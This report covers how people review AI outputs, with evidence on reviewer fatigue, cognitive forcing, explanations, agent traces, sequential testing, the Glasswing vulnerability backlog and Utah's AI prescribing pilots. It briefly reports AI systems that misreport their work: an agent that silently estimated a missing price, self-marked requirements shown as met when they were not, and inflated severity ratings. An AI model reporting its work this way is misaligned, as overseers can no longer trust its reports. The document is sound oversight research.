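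Rest rules between shifts are harder to judge. *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists* describes a hospital that limits shifts to 12 hours and requires 24 hours of rest before a night shift and 48 hours after. The juniors' reports needed no more corrections at night than during the day. But they wrote fewer reports at night, about 20 an hour instead of 26, so the rest rules may not be the reason.

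Other limits are only proposals. Obaro and colleagues suggest at least 20 minutes per bowel scan and a half-hour break after four scans. *The Supervision Paradox* (Naito, 2026) proposes daily caps on cases, a ban on approving outputs in batches, and compulsory rotation between types of task. Naito argues that AI output can keep growing while human attention cannot, so review will become a formality unless organisations limit the output. The argument is theoretical and covers only high-stakes outputs that no statistical or mechanical check can verify. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend rotation, and training in recognising fatigue.

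An organisation that wants to cap daily checks can start with the time available. Five hours of reviewing at five minutes per check allows 60 checks a day. The organisation also has to decide what happens to the 61st output. If it must go out the same day, either nobody checks it or someone works late.

### What a second reviewer adds

A second reviewer doubles the work but catches far fewer new errors than the first. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* covers 99,013 mammograms that two people read without seeing each other's decisions. The first readers recalled 2,928 women and found 616 cancers. The second readers recalled another 612 women and found another 82 cancers. At the average pace in the English study, first readers would find one cancer about every three hours (161 readings), and second readers would find one extra cancer about every 23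 hours (roughly 1,200 readings). According to *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, two readers are standard in Europe, while one is the norm in the United States.

Many hospitals also require two nurses to check high-risk drugs. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older comparison that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medications with two nurses and 2.98 with one. At that rate, a second nurse prevents about one error for every 1,160 medications checked. A systematic review described in *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* found too little evidence to say that double checking reduces errors, partly because most studies did not establish whether the nurses had checked independently.

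Staff often do not complete every step of a double check. *Opioid Room of Horrors* describes a simulation in which they carried out a median of one of the seven steps. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* lists the usual obstacles, including interruptions, heavy workloads, having no free colleague and believing that the check is unnecessary. The disappointing results of double checking may therefore be poor evidence of what two careful, independent checks could achieve.

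A second reviewer who knows that a colleague has already signed off on a case has less reason to check it carefully, and may also be influenced by the colleague's judgment. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* examined this with data from about 1.1 million women. When the first reader recalled a woman, the second was more likely to recall her too if the first decision was visible. Because the two readers agreed, the case did not get the third opinion that a disagreement would have triggered. Hiding the first decision reduced recalls and raised the share of recalled women who had cancer from 20.6% to 22.1%, but did not clearly change the number of cancers found.

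In that study, seeing the first decision did harm mainly by causing extra false alarms. In an office where the first reviewer nearly always approves, the same influence would probably cause missed errors instead.

Two readers can still share weaknesses when the second cannot see the first's decision. *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)* points out that both readers normally go through a batch in the same order, so their attention might lapse on the same cases. The trial reversed the order for one reader, but this made no difference in short sessions.

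A reviewer's time may be better spent on an unread output than on a second check of one already reviewed. If a first check catches 70% of errors and a second catches half of the rest, as Swain and Guttmann's estimate for routine work suggests, the second check catches only 15% of all errors. The second check is then the better use of time only if the expected harm from errors, before any checking, is almost five times as high in the reviewed output as in the unread one.

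### The software-flaw backlog of 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which uses its AI models to find security flaws in widely used software. Part of the work covers open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteer maintainers. Anthropic's (2026) running totals for this part show that, by 2 November, the models had reported far more possible flaws than people had checked and fixed.

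| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by AI | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Reported directly, without an independent check | 3,225 |
| Patched | 629 |

*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck counted only 217 flaws marked fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and another 4,866 reported to maintainers. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) adds that Anthropic knows of 629 patches, including those 217, and that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data.

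The trend depends heavily on how fixes are counted. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that the AI added 11,813 findings between early September and early November, while the ledger gained 15 fixes. Anthropic's count of patches rose by 208 in the same period, from the 421 recorded in Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026). Even by Anthropic's count, the AI found more than 50 possible flaws for every patch.

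A person validating a flaw reproduces it, judges how serious it is, checks whether a fix already exists and writes a report. A maintainer then has to design and release a patch. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) puts the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks, and adds that some maintainers asked the company to slow down its reports. Hiring more people to validate flaws would have made the maintainers' queue longer.

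Waiting also wastes validation work. The number of findings marked as duplicates rose from two in September to more than 1,600 in November. VulnCheck attributes the increase to delay, because the longer a finding waits, the more likely somebody else is to report it first. Some of the increase may reflect how rarely Anthropic updates the ledger.

Anthropic has since passed more of the checking to maintainers. It sends unverified reports to those who ask for them, and in October it launched a scanner whose findings maintainers sort themselves. Maintainers of the data-transfer tool curl published 34 reports from Anthropic. According to VulnCheck, they found that 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as minor vulnerabilities and had yet to assess nine.

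The outside firms, by contrast, confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed. But they count a real bug as valid even if the maintainer sees no need to fix it, and curl is only one of 680 projects. Garrity found that Claude rated the severity of 91.5% of a set of flaws as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. When the AI marks nine out of ten reports as urgent, its ratings are little help in deciding which to read first.

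AI can also write patches, but somebody has to check those too. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had two models patch six complex flaws in a range of scenarios. Few of the patches closed every known route of attack without changing how the software behaved.

### Matching reviewers to the work

The Glasswing backlog also shows that different reviewers are good at judging different things. A security firm can reproduce a flaw, but the maintainer can better judge whether an attacker could reach the affected code. In the *Opioid Room of Horrors* simulation, doctors were more likely to notice a documented allergy, while nurses and healthcare assistants more reliably checked expiry dates. Seniority is therefore a poor guide to who should check what. A better way to assign checks is to list the kinds of error that matter and ask who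 has recently dealt with each.

Less specialised staff can take on part of a check. In a British lung-screening trial reported in *The impact of trained radiographers as concurrent readers*, radiologists took an average of 7.0 to 12.4 minutes per scan when reading alone and 6.2 to 8.6 minutes with a trained radiographer as a concurrent reader. The time saved has to be weighed against the radiographer's time, and a radiologist who can see someone else's marks no longer checks the scan independently.

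Reviewers also need regular unaided work to keep the skill that checking requires. Partridge and colleagues report that the British mammogram readers in their study each read at least 5,000 cases a year, including at least 1,500 as the first reader. At the English average of 69 seconds per case, 5,000 cases take about 96 hours. No comparable figure exists for people who review AI outputs, so an employer has to choose one and check whether unaided performance declines. If reviewers spend one day in ten working without the AI, the team needs about 11% more people.

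### Who should pay for review

Mitchell and colleagues argue that developers, deployers (the organisations that put an AI system to use) and users should share the work of oversight, but that almost all of it now falls on users.

The case for charging developers for checks is that they can correct a fault for all customers at once, and that paying gives them a reason to make fewer errors. But developers' reviewers know little about each customer's circumstances, and developers will probably pass the cost on in their prices.

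Deployers decide how many outputs to produce and how much time reviewers get, and they keep the savings from automation. If they also pay for review, they can see whether the AI is worth using. In the customer-service example, six reviewers at $48 an hour add about 52 cents to the cost of each reply. If the AI saves less than that per reply, the company would do better without it. The main objection is that a small clinic or school cannot afford to test a model thoroughly, and thousands of them would repeat the same work.

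Users know best what they wanted, and they can sometimes check an output in seconds. Some maintainers asked Anthropic for unfiltered reports. But users often lack the time and training to check properly, and they have no control over how many errors reach them.

Whoever controls the volume of AI outputs should bear most of the cost of checking them, because an organisation that pays nothing for checking has little reason to limit what it sends. This is usually the deployer. In Glasswing it is Anthropic, which accepts part of this responsibility in its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* policy by promising human-reviewed reports where possible, at a pace that suits maintainers. Developers should also pay for what only they can provide, such as a record of how the AI reached each result. Users should have to do only the checks that depend on their own knowledge, and should be free to refuse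 outputs they have no time to check.

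## Designing the individual review

Designing a review means deciding whether the reviewer sees the AI's answer straight away, what evidence comes with it, what question the reviewer answers, how the form records disagreement, and who acts on that disagreement. Several popular designs make reviewers more confident without helping them catch more errors.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

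Cognitive forcing means arranging a task so that people must think before accepting an AI's answer. In the most common version, reviewers commit to an answer before seeing the AI's, and may then revise their own. The aim is to prevent automation bias by having reviewers look at the evidence first.

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues tested the idea with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals and picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI made suggestions, a quarter of which were wrong. Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others first had to make their own decision, wait 30 seconds or click a button. These three kinds of forcing worked about equally well.

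| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Correct overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing more than tripled the rate at which people caught the AI's errors, though people without AI still did far better on those cases. Overall accuracy barely changed because, as *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) points out, forcing also made people rely less on correct suggestions. The table implies that accuracy on cases the AI got right fell from about 72% to 67%.

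Later results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study with 373 participants in which three kinds of forcing failed to reduce the AI's influence on judgements of whether psychiatric patients would become violent. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested forcing with a malfunctioning AI.

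In their trial, 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half saw the AI's recommendation before they answered. The others answered first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answers. All had read that the AI was 96% accurate in earlier tests. In the trial, its accuracy was 90% for the first ten sounds, then 60%, 50% and finally 0%. For the last ten, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong.

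Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Judging first gave no overall benefit, and in the last block the group that judged first got 52% correct, compared with 65% for those who didn't. Since there were only two possible answers, anyone who realised that the AI was now always wrong could have scored 100% by choosing the opposite. Afterwards, only 12.5% volunteered that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, only 37.5% said they had noticed any.

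In the group that judged first, participants' initial answers did not get measurably worse from block to block, so some participants gave up correct answers. Their confidence in their own judgement fell faster than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the 96% figure led participants to doubt themselves instead of the AI.

Schlicker and colleagues caution that participants worked in a laboratory, without a patient to examine, and that many were still in training. The AI got worse quickly and always in the same order, whereas real faults may be subtler or intermittent. The mismatched pictures also make it impossible to tell what caused the results in the last block. With only 24 people in each group, the 12.5-point difference in that block, taken alone, could be due to chance. The trial is therefore stronger evidence that judging first failed to help than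 that it does harm.

They also offer two definitions of successful oversight. Under the first, people working with the AI do better than the AI alone. Under the second, they do no worse than people working without it. No block met both definitions. In the first block, participants fell short of the AI's 90%. In the other three, they beat the AI but did worse than the unaided first answers. An organisation that wants protection against a faulty AI should insist on the second definition, because a faulty AI is easy to outperform.

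The order of judgement made little difference in a trial with a better AI. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) had 70 American physicians work through written cases with a version of GPT-4. Those who saw the AI's opinion before giving their own scored 85%, and those who saw it afterwards scored 82%, a gap that could be due to chance. Physicians without AI scored 75%.

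The trial also showed how a review can accidentally let the reviewer's answer influence the AI's. When physicians judged first, they pasted their answers into the AI along with the case, and the AI was supposed to assess the case independently before considering them. In a sample of these cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it had not seen them. The AI therefore has to commit to its answer before it can see the reviewer's.

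Having reviewers judge a case before they see the AI's answer takes time and can't be relied on to raise the catch rate. It more dependably provides a record of what they thought before the AI could influence them. Suppose the participants in the heart-sound trial were right 75% of the time on their own, and their mistakes were unrelated to the AI's. Their first answers would have differed from the AI's in 30% of cases in the first block and 75% in the last. A program that counted these disagreements could have raised an alarm even though most participants noticed nothing.

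### Explanations, sources and confidence displays

Explanations often make reviewers more likely to accept an AI's answer whether or not it is right, even though many systems include them to help reviewers notice faulty reasoning. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) cites a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues and two from 2025, all of which found this effect. An AI that has reached a wrong answer will usually produce an explanation that supports it.

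*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) measured what share of the answers people accepted were wrong. It was 42% when they saw the AI's step-by-step reasoning and 44% when they saw a summary of it. The share was lowest when they saw points both for and against the answer.

The format matters for experts too. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, 2026) gave 101 radiologists 20 cases each. Some worked alone, and the rest received GPT-4's diagnosis in one of three formats. The ranges in the table cover cases with correct and incorrect explanations.

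| Format | AI's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Followed a correct diagnosis | Followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5 points | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Ranked list of five | 65% (first choice) | 2.5 points | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12 points | 91–94% | 30% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists identify errors. The last column gives little support for this, since radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as without it. Part of the gain came from the AI being right more often when it had to reason in steps. An analysis that adjusted for this still favoured the step-by-step format. The ranked list had the clearest effect on errors, and that effect was harmful. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five named options looks complete, so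 readers stop considering anything else.

Sources are more useful than explanations because they give the reviewer something to check the answer against. *Is That Clear?* (2026) describes research in which explanations made people rely more on an AI's answers, while sources helped them reject wrong ones. Both made people less willing to ask follow-up questions. However, presentation can undo the benefit. *VArify* (2026) cites a study in which experts in knowledge graphs (diagrams of linked facts) put too much trust in wrong answers that came with helpful-looking visualisations.

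Confidence displays have a weaker record than their popularity suggests. In the meal experiment, people who saw the AI's confidence whenever it was uncertain did no better than people who saw only the explanation. Expressing doubt in words may work better than showing a number. *Is That Clear?* cites evidence that people rely less on an AI that expresses doubt in the first person ("I'm not sure, but..."). Confidence is usually more useful for deciding which outputs to send to a reviewer than for helping the reviewer judge them.

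### Warnings about AI error

Warning reviewers that the AI can be wrong takes almost no effort, and some evidence suggests that it works. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) asked 175 students to classify pictures of tissue samples by which colour of cell was more common. An AI gave correct advice on every type of sample except one, on which it was always wrong.

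On samples where the AI's recommendation was wrong, students who had read that 20% of its recommendations were wrong made errors 13% of the time, compared with 20% for students who had read that 80% were correct and 29% for those who had read neither statement. Only the difference between the first and last groups was clearly more than chance, and only in the second half of the samples they classified with AI. The warning did not make students noticeably worse on samples where the AI was right.

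In a second experiment with 198 people, a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes cut errors on the misleading samples from about 30% to 17%. When the researchers then switched the AI off, people who had been warned misclassified 14% of such samples, while those who had not been warned still misclassified about 28%, apparently because they had learned the AI's mistake. In a third experiment, people who had AI and a warning still made more errors than people who worked without it.

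These were short sessions on a task that participants could do almost perfectly without help, so the effect may be smaller on harder tasks or fade over months. The "Verify" label in Skitka's flight simulator had no effect. A sensible warning gives the number of recent errors on the kind of case under review, and changes when that number does.

### The cost of verification

A check works best when confirming an answer takes much less effort than producing it. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* treats checking as a choice in which people weigh the effort against the benefit. *AI Watchdog* reports that, across five studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, people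 defer to an AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. Reviewers who get no help will therefore check hard-to-verify outputs the least.

Suppose an AI reports that a 60-page contract has a 90-day notice period, which would take a reviewer 20 minutes to find by hand. If the AI gives no reference, the reviewer has to search the contract, and the AI has saved no time. If it links to the clause, the check takes two minutes. Even if 5% of such answers are wrong and the reviewer has to redo them by hand, the average time is three minutes (2 + 5% of 20).

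A source makes checking easier only if it leads to the exact passage. *VArify* notes that citations can leave people with a great deal to read. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI answers faster with selected passages or an AI explanation than with the full document. They were just as accurate overall, but somewhat less accurate on lists and summaries. A passage can confirm what an answer includes, but not that it leaves nothing out. The contract might have an amendment on page 58 that changes the notice period. To find omissions, the reviewer needs to do a separate search, such as looking for every use of the word "notice".

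Reviewers can use tests to do part of a check with almost no effort. A program can add up the lines of an invoice and compare the sum with the total, and a programmer can run AI-written code on inputs for which the right result is known. The expected results should come from the reviewer or another independent source, because if the AI misunderstood the request, its own tests will probably contain the same misunderstanding and the code will pass.

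Smaller units help because the reviewer can check each one separately and see where an error began. Someone who receives only the result of a ten-step calculation has to redo all ten steps to verify it. *AI Watchdog* cites a system that split data analysis into subgoals and assumptions that users could edit, which made the results easier to verify and correct. But units that are each correct can still be inconsistent with one another, as when one part of a report uses monthly figures and the next uses annual ones, so the reviewer also needs to check the whole output.

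### Reviewing an agent's work

Most AI agents display a trace, a record of their plan, actions and reasons, often with screenshots. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of whether people can catch errors by reading a web-browsing agent's traces. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

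In the first study, participants supervised three tasks at once, with a trace that listed every action. Of the 31 attempts that reached an answer, 16 got it wrong. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. In six attempts, the agent could not find the child's ticket price and estimated it, and only three of the six participants noticed. Many participants in the study found the trace long and repetitive.

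The second study tried three kinds of summary. Participants caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants spent almost nine minutes per answer with the list, compared with six and a half with the others. Each summary came with different tasks, so this ranking is tentative. People who accepted wrong answers often explained that the process looked reasonable. This mistake is easy to make with a flowchart, because the plan can be sensible even if the agent carried out one step badly.

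In the third study, the researchers compared the original interface with one that combined the list with the full trace and linked each requirement to its evidence. The counts in the first two rows follow from the published percentages and averages.

| | Original trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time when catching an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
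| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new interface saved some time and may have prevented a few false alarms, but the catch rate stayed at 54%. People who missed errors also felt more confident. One likely reason is that the interface put a green tick beside each requirement that the agent's own record listed as met, even if the record was wrong. A safer design leaves the boxes empty for the reviewer to tick after opening the evidence. It should also list what the agent looked for and did not find, because participants could verify individual facts but could not tell whether the search had been thorough.

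### Asking the question and recording the answer

If a form's only question is "Is this correct?", the reviewer can answer without looking at the output. More demanding questions have had mixed results. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for writing tasks. Those who answered questions about a plan's assumptions accepted fewer flawed plans than those who answered "what if" questions, but not clearly fewer than those who answered no questions. After adjustment for differences between participants and tasks, the assumptions group was less accurate than the group that answered no questions. This is too little evidence to recommend either kind of question.

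It is more reliable to ask the reviewer for a fact found only in the evidence, such as the date of the latest blood test. This ensures that the reviewer has opened the record, though it doesn't guarantee careful thought.

In their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues let people answer "yes", "no" or "insufficient information" and give a reason. Without the third option, reviewers who cannot tell would have to guess, and approval is usually the easier guess. Accepting and rejecting should also take the same effort, because tired reviewers will approve if approval takes one click and rejection requires a written explanation.

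The system should store the reviewer's first answer, the AI's answer and the final decision separately. If the final decision overwrites the first answer, nobody can tell whether the reviewer agreed with the AI from the start or switched to its answer. When the two disagree on something serious, a second reviewer can judge both answers without knowing which is the AI's. Reviewers should then learn the outcome. In a study by Faas and colleagues, the people who checked AI grading wanted to compare notes with other reviewers and to understand where the AI was weak.

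### A review screen for a medication change

In the earlier example, hospital pharmacists check 500 AI-proposed medication changes a week, with six minutes for each. Suppose a blood test suggests that a patient's kidneys are getting worse, so the AI proposes halving the dose of a drug that the kidneys remove from the body.

| Step | What the screen shows | What the pharmacist enters |
|---|---|---|
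| 1. Judge | Age, weight, current drugs and dated kidney results, without the AI's proposal | The right dose, or "cannot tell" |
| 2. Compare | The AI's dose, the weight and test result it used, the dosing rule with a link to the exact passage, and any data it could not find | The date of the latest kidney result, and whether the AI used it |
| 3. Test | A separate program's calculation of the dose from the latest data, and a notice: "About ten of last month's proposals were wrong" | The reason for any difference between the doses |
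| 4. Decide | Four buttons of equal size | Accept, correct, reject or insufficient information, with a reason from a short list |

Judging first is practical here because a pharmacist can work out a dose in a minute or two. It would take too long for the 60-page contract. The AI never receives the pharmacist's first answer.

If the pharmacist accepts the proposal and had entered the same dose at the start, the change goes to the ward. If the pharmacist switched to the AI's dose, a second pharmacist sees the patient's data and both doses, without labels, before anything changes. Some participants in the heart-sound trial gave up correct answers by switching in this way. If pharmacists switch in 10% of cases, the extra checks take 300 minutes a week. Corrections and rejections go to the prescribing doctor with the reason attached. Cases with insufficient information also go to the doctor, marked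 with the time of the next dose, because the current dose may be the dangerous one.

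## Running repeated cycles of prediction and check

Reviewers decide what happens to each output, and repeated reviews also build up a record of how often the AI is right. An organisation can use that record to decide whether people should check more or fewer of the AI's outputs.

### How the cycle works

In a prediction-and-check cycle, the AI commits to an output, and someone independently establishes the truth. The organisation then scores the output and logs the result. People adjust how much they check based on the accumulated results.

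Suppose an AI reads the totals on scanned invoices. The system stores each total with the date, the AI's version number and its stated confidence, and nobody can edit the entry later. A clerk who hasn't seen the AI's answer types in the total from the original invoice, and a program compares the two. If the AI's record meets a standard that the company wrote down in advance, clerks start checking only a sample of the totals this way. If the record gets worse, they return to checking every total.

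The record is misleading if any of this goes wrong. A clerk who sees the AI's total before working out their own will copy some of the AI's mistakes into the figure used to check it. Without a standard set in advance, a manager with a backlog can always find a reason to reduce the checks.

The statistician Philip Dawid developed a theory of such records in 1984. He called it prequential, a blend of "predictive" and "sequential". A forecaster makes a prediction, sees the outcome, and then makes the next prediction, possibly having learned something. Dawid argued that one should judge the forecaster only by the predictions it made and their outcomes, not by its method or what it would have predicted in other circumstances. By this standard, an AI gets no credit for explaining its predictions convincingly.

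If the AI states its confidence, the score can take that into account. The Brier score, which meteorologists have used since the 1950s, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the prediction was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better. If an AI is 90% confident in each of ten outputs and nine are right, its average score is (9 × 0.01 + 0.81) ÷ 10 = 0.090. With 99% confidence and the same results, its score would be 0.098, which is worse because the AI was overconfident.

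### What a clean record proves

Suppose reviewers check 100 outputs and find no errors. If the AI's true error rate is p, the chance of 100 correct outputs in a row is (1 − p)^100, which falls to 5% when p is about 3%. An AI with a higher error rate would have a more than 95% chance of making at least one error, so the upper limit on the true error rate is about 3% at 95% confidence. After n checks without an error, the limit is about 3 ÷ n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

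The rule assumes that reviewers catch every error. If they catch only 70%, the limit has to be divided by 0.7.

| Checks without an error | Highest plausible error rate | With a 70% catch rate | Work at five minutes per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 4.3% | 8 hours |
| 500 | 0.6% | 0.86% | 42 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.14% | 250 hours |

A record with errors is still useful, but each error raises the limit, to about 4.7 ÷ n after one and 6.3 ÷ n after two. To show that the error rate is below 1%, an organisation needs about 300 checks with no errors, 470 with one or 630 with two.

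Teams have to fix the number of checks in advance. If they instead restart the count after each error and stop at the first run of 100 correct outputs, even a poor AI will eventually pass. An AI that is wrong 3% of the time needs about 670 outputs on average to produce such a run.

The organisation also has to check a random sample of the outputs it cares about. A clean record on 3,000 printed invoices is almost no evidence of accuracy on handwritten ones.

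### Deciding as the results come in

A sequential test lets an organisation stop checking as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Abraham Wald developed the method during the Second World War to inspect military supplies. For example, a hospital might be willing to accept an AI with a 1% error rate but not one with a 3% error rate, and allow a 5% risk of each mistake: rejecting the better AI or accepting the worse one.

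After each check, the test compares how likely the result would be at the two error rates. An error is three times as likely at 3% as at 1%, and a correct output is about 0.98 times as likely (0.97 ÷ 0.99). The hospital multiplies these ratios together across checks and stops when the product reaches 19 (0.95 ÷ 0.05) or falls to 1/19.

Reviewers can do the same thing with a score that starts at 0. Each correct output subtracts 1 and each error adds 54. The hospital accepts the AI if the score reaches −145 and rejects it if the score reaches +145. An AI that makes no errors is therefore accepted after 145 outputs, and each error adds 54 to the number of correct outputs it needs. Three errors in the first 20 outputs are enough for rejection.

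A sequential test, which can stop after any check, can be used to decide whether an AI's error rate is 1% or 3%. It takes about 290 checks on average if the true rate is 1% and about 200 if it is 3%. A test with a fixed number of checks and the same risks of a wrong decision would need about 500. But the sequential test only chooses between the two rates. It can settle on 1% after 145 correct outputs in a row, although by the rule of three an error rate of 2% is still plausible at that point.

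Missed errors weaken the test. If reviewers catch 70% of errors, an AI that is wrong 3% of the time will appear wrong 2.1% of the time, and the chance of accepting it rises from 5% to about a third. The hospital can correct for this by testing 0.7% against 2.1%, which takes about 207 correct outputs in a row instead of 145. It first has to know the catch rate, which it can measure by planting known mistakes.

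### Utah's prescribing pilot

In October 2026, Utah began testing a gradual reduction in physician review of an app's prescriptions for real patients. The app, from Nolla Health, scans an adult's face, asks about the patient's health, diagnoses acne and prescribes a cream or gel. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes three stages of physician review, and ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the number of patients in the first two. The last column of the table assumes that each patient gets one prescription and that physicians catch every error.

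| Stage | Physician review | Highest plausible error rate after a clean record |
|---|---|---|
| 1: first 100 patients | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before it goes to a pharmacy | 3% |
| 2: up to 500 patients | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 0.6% over all 500 |
| 3: later patients | A physician reviews 10% of each month's prescriptions, and every case with a side effect or an escalation | 3% for a month with 1,000 prescriptions |

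Published accounts differ on the details. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) mentions a single physician in stage 1, daily reviews in stage 2 and weekly samples in stage 3. The pilot ends on 5 October 2027.

Stage 1 is good at revealing common faults but not rare ones. If one prescription in 20 were wrong, at least one error would almost certainly appear among the first 100. If one in 1,000 were wrong, the chance of an error appearing would be only about 10%. Physicians can also stop any error they notice before it reaches a patient.

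To move to the next stage, Nolla needs at least 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. With 100 prescriptions, it can have no more than five disagreements. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its earlier recommendations. An AI with a true agreement rate of 96% would still fail the agreement requirement about one time in five, and one with a true rate of 93% would pass it about three times in ten, so 100 cases are too few to reliably distinguish the two rates.

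The AI must also have missed no "hard stops", rules that exclude patients such as minors and pregnant women. These rules are tested only when such a patient applies. If five of the first 100 patients should trigger a hard stop and all five do, the true miss rate could still be as high as 45%. The state also has outside auditors stress-test the rules, which checks them much better than waiting for such patients to apply.

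In stage 2, the record becomes more informative, but errors now reach patients before anyone reviews them. If 1% of prescriptions are wrong, about four of the 400 patients who join in this stage will receive a wrong one. A decision that has already taken effect may also influence the physician.

Stage 3 can detect a large deterioration, but slowly. Suppose the app issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and its error rate rises from 1% to 3%. The monthly sample of 100 would then contain three errors on average instead of one, but in about one month in five it would contain one error or none. Reviewing every reported side effect helps detect harm that patients notice, but it won't reveal a cream that does nothing.

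None of these stages could rule out a severe harm that affects one patient in 10,000. Protection against such harms has to come mainly from limiting what the AI can do, and Utah allows only low-risk creams and gels. If a severe adverse event occurs, the company must report it within 24 hours and return to physician review of every prescription. These safeguards make the design reasonable for acne, but the same sample sizes would be far too small for a drug that could kill one patient in 1,000.

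### What counts as the truth

Nolla's record compares the AI with physicians' opinions. It doesn't show whether the treatment works. Patients may not know that for two or three months, but stage 1 can end after four weeks.

Results from an earlier Utah pilot show how uncertain such opinions can be. In that pilot, Doctronic's AI decides whether to renew existing prescriptions. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the first physician agreed with 91% of the AI's recommendations to renew. A second physician reviewed the cases where the first had asked for more information. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate.

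The second figure favors the AI because only disagreements got a second opinion, which could only raise the AI's score. The second physician sided with the AI in about two-thirds of these cases. A second physician might also have disagreed with the AI in some of the cases where the first agreed. A fairer procedure would send a random sample of all cases to the second physician, without showing the first physician's decision.

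The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* slides report that physicians agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with each other. This is encouraging, but it means that agreement cannot show whether the AI is better or worse than a typical physician. Where physicians often disagree, the log should record how much harm a mistake could do. Doctronic has analysed its disagreements this way. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status report after about three months, states that none of the reported cases rated worse than "minor-to-moderate risk".

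Utah has since tightened the condition for reducing checks on Doctronic's AI. The pilot could originally move to its second phase after 250 prescriptions in total, whereas now each group of medications needs 250 of its own. With no errors in 250 checks, the upper limit on the error rate is 1.2%, but only for the mix of drugs checked. If a group had accounted for 20 of those prescriptions, its error rate could still have been as high as 14%.

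### People do not always learn from outcomes

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether staff who see the results of an AI's decisions every day can judge it without a formal record. They ran two experiments with 223 physicians. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients highly sensitive to a new treatment and half less sensitive. The physician decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether that patient recovered.

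The labels were meaningless because both groups had the same chance of recovery. The treatment worked in the first experiment but not in the second.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 105 | 118 |
| Recovery with treatment | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without treatment | 20% | 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Less sensitive" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
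| Effectiveness rating for "highly sensitive" patients (0 to 100) | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Effectiveness rating for "less sensitive" patients | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both | 50 | 0 |

The labels had a large effect on treatment (0.91 and 0.95 standard deviations in the two experiments) and a slightly smaller one on the ratings (0.70 and 0.69). In the first experiment, physicians who thought the AI was more reliable were no more influenced by its labels when deciding whom to treat.

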